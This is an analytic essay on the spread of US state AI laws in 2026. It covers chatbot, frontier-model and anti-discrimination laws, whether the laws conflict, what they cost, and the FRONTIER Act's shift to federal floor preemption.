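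Two weeks into 2026, Ball wrote in *The AI Patchwork Emerges*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the number of substantive bills was no longer small and that there were now too many for him to cover carefully. New York's AB 8595 would require every developer of generative AI, including open-source developers, to publish the web address of every source of its training data. Tennessee's SB 1493 would make it a serious felony to train a model that can form an emotional relationship with a user. Missouri's HB 1747 would require anyone who shares an image, video or audio file that AI has created or modified to label it. Ball thinks the bill's definition is loose enough to cover a modern camera's autofocus.

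Ball's examples are striking, but he doesn't say how many such bills there were. Some of them also aren't "substantive" in the sense MultiState uses to sort bills. The Missouri bill would bind anyone who shares a picture, and a Washington bill he criticises would restrict what schools do with AI. He tends to call bills "laws", which makes the situation in mid-January sound further advanced than it was.

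Ball was right, at least about chatbots. Chatbot bills made up 3.8% of the Future of Privacy Forum's 2025 list, or eight or nine bills. The Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) reports nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills for 2026. The two lists may use different rules, and the 2025 list may have put some chatbot bills under other headings, but those differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold increase. According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, most of the active bills early in the 2026 session would have made chatbots disclose that they are not human, a duty that falls on companies.

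Many of these bills passed. Brennen sorts the 2026 laws by topic rather than by mandate, but almost all the laws under some topics impose duties on companies. By 1 July, states had enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar products, compared with two in 2025. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, who count chatbot laws more broadly, name five states that passed them in 2025. States had also enacted at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI by 1 July. MultiState's November list includes three such laws for 2025, from Maryland, Nebraska and Texas.

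Together these two topics account for about 20 of the 109 AI laws that Brennen had counted by July, or 18%. In 2025, *all* private-sector mandates combined made up nearly the same share, and the 18% excludes the new rules on pricing and professional licensing. The number of AI laws fell slightly from the same point in 2025, but the proportion that bind companies has almost certainly risen. More laws followed in the second half of the year. California enacted several bills on chatbots and digital replicas, and Illinois will require independent audits of some large frontier developers (Jones 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

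The broadest proposals did badly over the same months. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of general laws against algorithmic discrimination, which Ball had been fighting since early 2025. Colorado cut back its AI Act, and Connecticut dropped its broad model and enacted a narrower law. New York's Senate did pass a broad bill, S 1169, and sent it to the Assembly in June, according to Engine. So the states have been adding mandates for particular products and industries while retreating from rules for AI in general. A company that makes companion chatbots has far more rules to follow than it did in 2025, while one that uses AI to screen job applicants may have fewer than it feared.

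### The advocates' reply

Thierer and his co-author Logan Kolas can reply that they worry mainly about bad ideas spreading, not bill totals. Their American Consumer Institute paper, *The AI Terrible Ten*, ranks ten kinds of regulation, gives at least one example of each, and marks which examples a governor has signed.

| Rank | Kind of regulation | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Fairness" and anti-bias rules | Colorado's AI Act | Signed |
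| 2 | Precautionary frameworks | Hawaii's AI Safety and Regulation Act | Proposed |
| 3 | Algorithmic pricing rules | New York's pricing disclosure act and California's antitrust amendments | Both signed |
| 4 | Automation taxes | New York's Robot Tax Act | Proposed |
| 5 | Omnibus packages | Florida's AI Bill of Rights | Proposed |
| 6 | Bans on AI mental health care | Nevada's AB 406 | Signed |
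| 7 | Frontier model safety | New York's RAISE Act | Signed |
| 8 | Labelling and provenance of AI content | California's AI Transparency Act amendments | Signed |
| 9 | Ownership of models and their output | Arkansas's ownership law | Signed |
| 10 | Criminal conduct "escalators" | Michigan's amendments to a 1931 act | Proposed |

The list is stronger evidence than the thousand-bill figure because it names specific rules that readers can look up and judge. Seven of its eleven examples are law, but not all seven regulate AI companies. Arkansas's law determines who owns trained models and AI-generated content, and MultiState doesn't include it among the private-sector mandates.

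Thierer and Kolas's evidence that bad ideas spread is mixed. R Street points out that legislators in several other states, including Texas and South Carolina, took up Colorado's approach to algorithmic discrimination. But Ball notes that bills of this type failed in every state in 2025, and Colorado has since retreated. Chatbot rules support the claim much better, because two states' companion-chatbot laws in 2025 became the basis for most of the 14 that followed. Frontier model rules have also spread, though more slowly, from California and New York to Illinois.

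R Street also expects California and New York to have "a much louder voice" than other states in national AI policy. Those two states passed ten of the 26 mandates on the list, which supports that view. A frontier developer is unlikely to build one model for California and another for everyone else, so SB 53 can affect how it works nationwide even if no other state passes a law. Counting laws doesn't rebut the complaint that one or two states can shape national policy, but the hundreds of bills that died in other legislatures don't strengthen it.

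## Do the state laws conflict, and what do they cost?

Where several state AI laws bind the same company, they mostly differ in how strict they are or in what extra duties they add. Advocates of preemption often call such laws "conflicting", but that word covers three situations with very different costs:

- Two laws contradict each other if a company can't obey one without breaking the other. It then has to build two products or leave a state.
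- Two laws differ in strictness if obeying the tougher one satisfies both. The company can follow the tougher law everywhere.
- Two laws impose separate duties if each requires something that the other doesn't. The company can obey both, but every such law adds work.

The technology trade group CCIA argues in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that contradictory state laws would force some developers to choose which state to obey and which to leave, but it names no two laws that would do this. The R Street Institute also calls state mandates "contradictory" without giving an example. Two laws contradict each other when one requires what the other forbids. This is probably rare because most mandates require a company to disclose something or forbid it to do something, and a company can nearly always disclose more or do less.

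Dean Ball's January essay in Hyperdimensional describes three usual outcomes of state lawmaking. States may converge on nearly identical laws. They may settle on a handful of frameworks, in which case the strictest usually becomes the national standard, as has happened with data privacy. Or they may produce a true patchwork of regimes too varied to sort into groups. Ball thought a true patchwork was possible and "perhaps even likely", because the new bills took several approaches to each topic. In his sense of the word, enough separate duties would make a patchwork even if no two laws contradicted each other.

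In his memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden argues that a consensus is growing among the states. He says the laws of 2023 to 2025 share an emphasis on transparency, safety and accountability, among other things, and that states have "very similar concerns". This is a good answer to Sacks's line about fifty states running in fifty directions, but it is less likely to satisfy a compliance lawyer, because convergence depends on the wording of the laws, and two states with the same worry about chatbots can still require different warnings.

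### The frontier-model laws

Three states regulate the developers of frontier models: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). According to Phillips-Robins and Singer's *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026), New York's original bill would have barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to SB 53 that copies California's text in many places. She signed the amended law on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Hayden's April memo still describes the deployment ban as part of the law, so it understates how much the states agree on frontier models.

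The table compares the main duties of a large developer that operates in all three states.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework and transparency reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Write one set, with small adjustments |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Work to 72 hours, and file in each state |
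| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | Pay for an audit |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes | Run one system for all staff |
| Disclosure statement and fees | No | Yes | Yes | File and pay in two states |
| Maximum penalty for repeat violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | Nothing extra |

The reporting deadlines differ in strictness but don't conflict, since a report filed within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and Illinois both allow only 24 hours. The developer still has to send its reports to different agencies, and a report written after three days will probably need an update.

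Illinois's audit is a separate duty and looks like the most expensive difference between the laws. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor must check whether the developer complies with the section on safety frameworks, assess its internal controls and recommend improvements. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that Illinois also requires summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months.

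Frazier and Thierer predicted in 2025 that a developer would need different auditors in different states. So far only one state requires an audit, and New York dropped the requirement they objected to. Their prediction could still come true if other states write their own audit rules. Virginia has ordered a study of one possible system, and New York's new AI office can add transparency requirements by regulation, without another legislative vote.

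Law firms that advise developers say the state laws overlap but still create extra work. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises clients to consider how to add Illinois to the compliance programmes they may already have for California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the shared template effectively a national standard, but warns that companies still need to plan state by state for the agencies, audits and whistleblower rules. OpenAI, whose chief executive had warned senators about 50 sets of rules, has endorsed the template, calling it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. State laws in this area have come close to Ball's convergence, with Illinois setting the strictest standard.

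These laws also give little support to the claim that state regulation hurts small firms most. New York's heaviest duties apply only to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the total, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out, so a large company can't avoid these duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary. California and Illinois use the same two thresholds. A developer with less revenue that trained such a model would still have some duties, including reporting incidents, but few small firms could afford a training run that large. A startup that builds its product on another company's model normally has no duties under any of the three laws.

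### Chatbot laws

The small-firm argument is stronger for chatbots, which cost far less to launch than a frontier model. California's SB 243 and Maine's HP 1154, both enacted in 2025, cover chatbot disclosure. According to Hayden, California requires a notice at the start of a conversation, and at regular intervals during long use, that the user is talking to a machine. Maine forbids businesses to use a chatbot in a way that would mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they say explicitly that it isn't. A company that shows California's notice to everyone has probably satisfied Maine's law too, so the disclosure rules differ only in strictness.

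California also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and New York requires a similar one. California has special protections for minors as well. These are separate duties, but a company can build the safeguards once and use them in every state.

The laws also cover different products. California's covers companion chatbots, while Maine's covers chatbots used in trade generally, including a shop's customer-service bot. A company has to work out which laws cover its product before it can decide what to build. R Street's complaint that each state has its own chatbot definitions is strongest on this point, because the legal work grows with every new law even if the software doesn't change.

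A company could skip some of that work by treating its product as covered everywhere, but that would shift some of the burden to its users. Florida's SB 1344, a 2026 bill that Ball examined, would have required a pop-up reminder every 60 minutes, with no exemption for small developers. If states chose different intervals, a company could satisfy all of them by using the shortest, but users in the other states would then get reminders that their own legislators hadn't required. R Street expects these notices to become as irritating as cookie banners.

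Some states' chatbot rules have no equivalent elsewhere. New Hampshire makes a chatbot's owners and operators civilly and criminally liable if it encourages a child towards self-harm, illegal drugs, sexual conduct or violence. Texas requires age checks on websites that offer a public tool for making sexual material harmful to minors, while California's and New Hampshire's chatbot laws don't require companies to verify age. A company can obey all of these laws at once, but it needs legal advice on each. With 14 more laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, this area is closer to Ball's true patchwork than the frontier-model laws are. Most of the 14 started from the same two templates, which limits how much they differ.

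### Colorado's AI Act

The advocates' main example of a costly law is the AI Act that Colorado passed in 2024. It gave developers and deployers a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in high-risk decisions. Deployers would have had to conduct impact assessments and disclose that they were using AI for these decisions, and developers would have had to publish reports on their products' risks. Those duties would have applied to many ordinary businesses that only buy software.

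Governor Polis called a special session in 2025 to rework Colorado's act, but legislators managed only to postpone it to 30 June 2026. They have since passed a replacement, SB 26-189, with a compliance date of 1 January 2027. According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, the new law is a disclosure regime under which employers that use algorithmic tools for high-stakes decisions have to tell the people affected.

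The 2024 duties apparently never took effect, so we can't learn from the act what complying with them costs in practice. Companies still spent two years preparing for a law whose content and starting date kept changing, and that uncertainty is itself costly. But the trouble came from one state's demanding rules, not from differences between states. The episode is also evidence that a state can retreat, though slowly, from a bad law without Congress forcing it to.

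### Can a lab train one model to several state standards?

Frazier and Thierer have a more ambitious argument for treating AI differently from other products. In an early 2026 article on R Street's website, they write that even the richest labs can't afford to train a model to two standards, "let alone 50". Their footnote for this claim cites Thierer's own testimony to Congress. They add that a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour in lasting ways, so a rule written for one state could affect the answers users get in every other state.

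Frazier and Thierer use the claim to get around a Supreme Court decision. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce, states may not burden that commerce too heavily even if Congress has done nothing. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court nevertheless upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in conditions below the state's standards. Frazier and Thierer argue that a key factor was the farmers' ability to adapt, for instance by raising some pigs for California and the rest as before, and that a lab can't divide a model in that way. They prefer the comparison with *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), in which the Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks because it interfered with a national transport network.

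The difference between pigs and AI models is real, but it may not be enough for a lab to win in court. In *Ross*, the Court refused to strike down a law merely because it had large effects on businesses in other states. A lab would normally have to show that the law discriminates against out-of-state firms or that its burdens clearly outweigh its benefits. Congress doesn't need the argument, because it can preempt state laws that the courts would uphold.

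The bigger weakness is that few enacted laws specify how to train a model. The three frontier laws use training compute to determine who is covered, but they require documents and reports. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that under the California and New York laws, companies choose their own safety methods and must then follow them. A lab can train a model once and describe that same training run to all three states. Two other rules on training data require only disclosure. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post summaries of their training data, as Roll Call reports, and one part of Connecticut's SB 1295, a wider privacy law, requires companies to disclose what data they use to train AI.

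Texas's HB 149 goes further, prohibiting the collection and use of biometric data to train AI for certain commercial purposes. A developer can comply by leaving that data out of its one national model, so Texas's rule becomes the standard for everyone. That may be a good reason to want a federal rule, but one model can still meet both Texas's standard and a looser one elsewhere.

Laws on what chatbots may say could also affect training, though a company can often comply by adding filters or further tuning a finished model, without a second full training run. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) warns that regulating development and regulating deployment become harder to tell apart when a law requires changes to how a company trains, tests or designs a model before release. Frazier and Thierer's worry would become serious if two states' laws demanded incompatible behaviour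 from the same model, but they don't cite two laws that do.

### What the laws cost

The cost of a patchwork is how much more it costs to obey all the state laws than to obey one national law with similar duties. The rest of the cost of obeying the state laws comes from regulation itself, and such a national law would impose it too. The best-known estimate doesn't measure either of these costs.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue. Wagener started from Penn Wharton's forecast that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $659 billion that year. He assumed the Treasury would collect 17.3% of that gain, or $114 billion, and did the same for the smaller gains in earlier years.

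Wagener's table labels the economy with this AI growth "GDP With Federal Preemption" and compares it with a baseline that has none of the growth. The calculation therefore attributes all of the growth that Penn Wharton expects from AI to preemption. But he argues only that without preemption, adoption would slow and "most" of the benefits would come after 2035. If preemption were responsible for a tenth of the gain, the same arithmetic would give $56 billion.

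The other $39 billion is savings on government contracts. Wagener started with $1.3 trillion of federal spending on professional services over ten years and a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI, a figure from CCIA's own research. He assumed that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%, and multiplied 15% by 20% to get a 3% saving. This is correct only if an extra 20% of *all* workers take up AI. If 40% of them already used it, a 20% increase would add eight percentage points, and the saving would be about $16 billion. He offers no evidence for the 20% under either reading.

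Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. In a separate CCIA calculation, Wagener puts the benefit at up to $269 billion over a decade, less than half as much. In CCIA's December 2026 release, Jones writes that inconsistent laws "can increase compliance costs" but gives no amount.

The evidence on small firms comes from a survey reported by Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce. It found that 65% of small businesses are concerned about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws, and that a third may scale back. The survey measures worry, and business owners may worry about laws that don't apply to them. Crenshaw also cites a projection that a California privacy regulator's rule on algorithms will cost businesses over half a billion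 dollars. That projection is for an actual rule, but it covers only one state, so it doesn't measure the cost of differences between states.

Nobody appears to have measured what companies spend on complying with several state AI laws at once. For many of the laws, it is too early to expect a figure. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws and Colorado's replacement act all take effect in January 2027, and Illinois's audits start a year later. Separate filings and legal reviews probably burden small companies more than large ones, as they do in other fields, but nobody in this debate has yet shown by how much.

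### The FRONTIER Act and floor preemption

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would deal with only part of the problem. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would create federal duties similar to those in the three state frontier laws, including published safety frameworks, incident reports and yearly audits for large developers. As introduced, it would also have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the bill's targets.

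On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary that changes this clause to floor preemption. The full text wasn't public at the end of the month. The change addresses a complaint from critics of the June draft, such as Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said the draft would turn state protections into "a federal ceiling".

A federal floor would leave the stricter state rules in place and add a federal regulator for frontier developers. If Congress kept the June draft's 15-day deadline for incident reports, New York's and Illinois's 72-hour rules would presumably stand. States could also pass stricter rules later. A floor removes only the differences below the federal minimum, and those were never the expensive ones, because a company that follows the strictest state's rules already exceeds the weaker ones.

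The states' own laws could reduce the duplication, however. California, New York and Illinois each let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own, and the FRONTIER Act's audits might be rigorous enough. Developers could then follow one set of rules even under a federal floor, but only as long as officials in all three states agreed that the federal standard was equivalent.

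Ball argues that preemption has to be broad because Congress can't remove so many different laws piece by piece. By that standard, even the July version of the FRONTIER Act was too narrow. It covered catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and expressly preserved laws that protect minors and rules on how people use AI. A company that makes companion chatbots would have just as many state laws to follow as before, whichever version passed.
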